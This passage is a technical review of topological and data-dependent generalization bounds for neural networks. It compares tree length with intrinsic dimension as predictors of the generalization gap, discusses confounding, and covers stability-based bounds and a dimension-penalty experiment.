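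They tested these measures on vision transformers and graph networks, mostly trained with Adam. In the table, each correlation is an average over comparisons in which only one setting changed, and all distances are loss-based.

| Network and data | Dimension, learning rate varies | Dimension, batch size varies | Tree length, learning rate varies | Tree length, batch size varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
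| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | −0.67 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
| Swin, CIFAR-100 | 0.69 | −0.47 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| GraphSage, MNIST | −0.28 | −0.26 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| GatedGCN, MNIST | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.97 |

Tree length is clearly the better predictor. *Algorithm- and Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds for Diffusion Models* (2025) also reports strong correlations for image generators. But changing one setting at a time does not remove the confounding, because that setting can still affect both the tree and the generalization gap. Tree length may even be more exposed to confounding than dimension, because doubling every distance doubles the length of the tree but leaves the slope, and so the dimension, unchanged.

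The geometry can also add only a little to these bounds. A trajectory of 5,000 points needs at most 5,000 balls to cover it, whatever its shape. With 50,000 examples and B = 1, the geometric term in the covering version of the bound is therefore at most 2√(2 ln 5,000/50,000), or 3.7 percentage points. The mutual information is harder to bound and can be infinite. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Leroux, Marcus and Roger, 2026) reports that no usable bound on it is known for SGD or Adam on deep networks.

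*Stability, Complexity and Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (Tuci, Bastian and colleagues, 2025) replaces the mutual information with a stability constant β, which limits how much the losses along the trajectory can change when one training example changes. The bound on the expected gap is proportional to β^(1/3), so it shrinks only as n^(−1/3) if β is proportional to 1/n. But researchers can estimate β by replacing some training examples and retraining.

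For a vision transformer and a graph network, Tuci and colleagues estimated bounds of 48% to 105% on the generalization gap, while the largest gaps were between 4.6% and 12.8%. They estimated β on only 500 held-out examples, so these bounds are not strict guarantees. The bounds also don't test the topological part of the theory, because Tuci and colleagues avoided estimating L by using the number of training steps in place of tree length or magnitude. Two trajectories with the same number of steps and the same β would therefore get the same bound, whatever their shapes.

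The main experiments in both papers still compare runs with different learning rates and batch sizes. A better test would change the geometry of the trajectory while keeping those settings fixed. Birdal and colleagues came closest in 2021, when they added the estimated dimension of the most recent weights to the loss of a small image classifier. Over ten runs, this raised test accuracy at every learning rate they tried, and the increase was significant at all but one. It helped most where ordinary training converged poorly. But the penalty also adds a new term to every update, which could help a poorly converging network for reasons unrelated to dimension.
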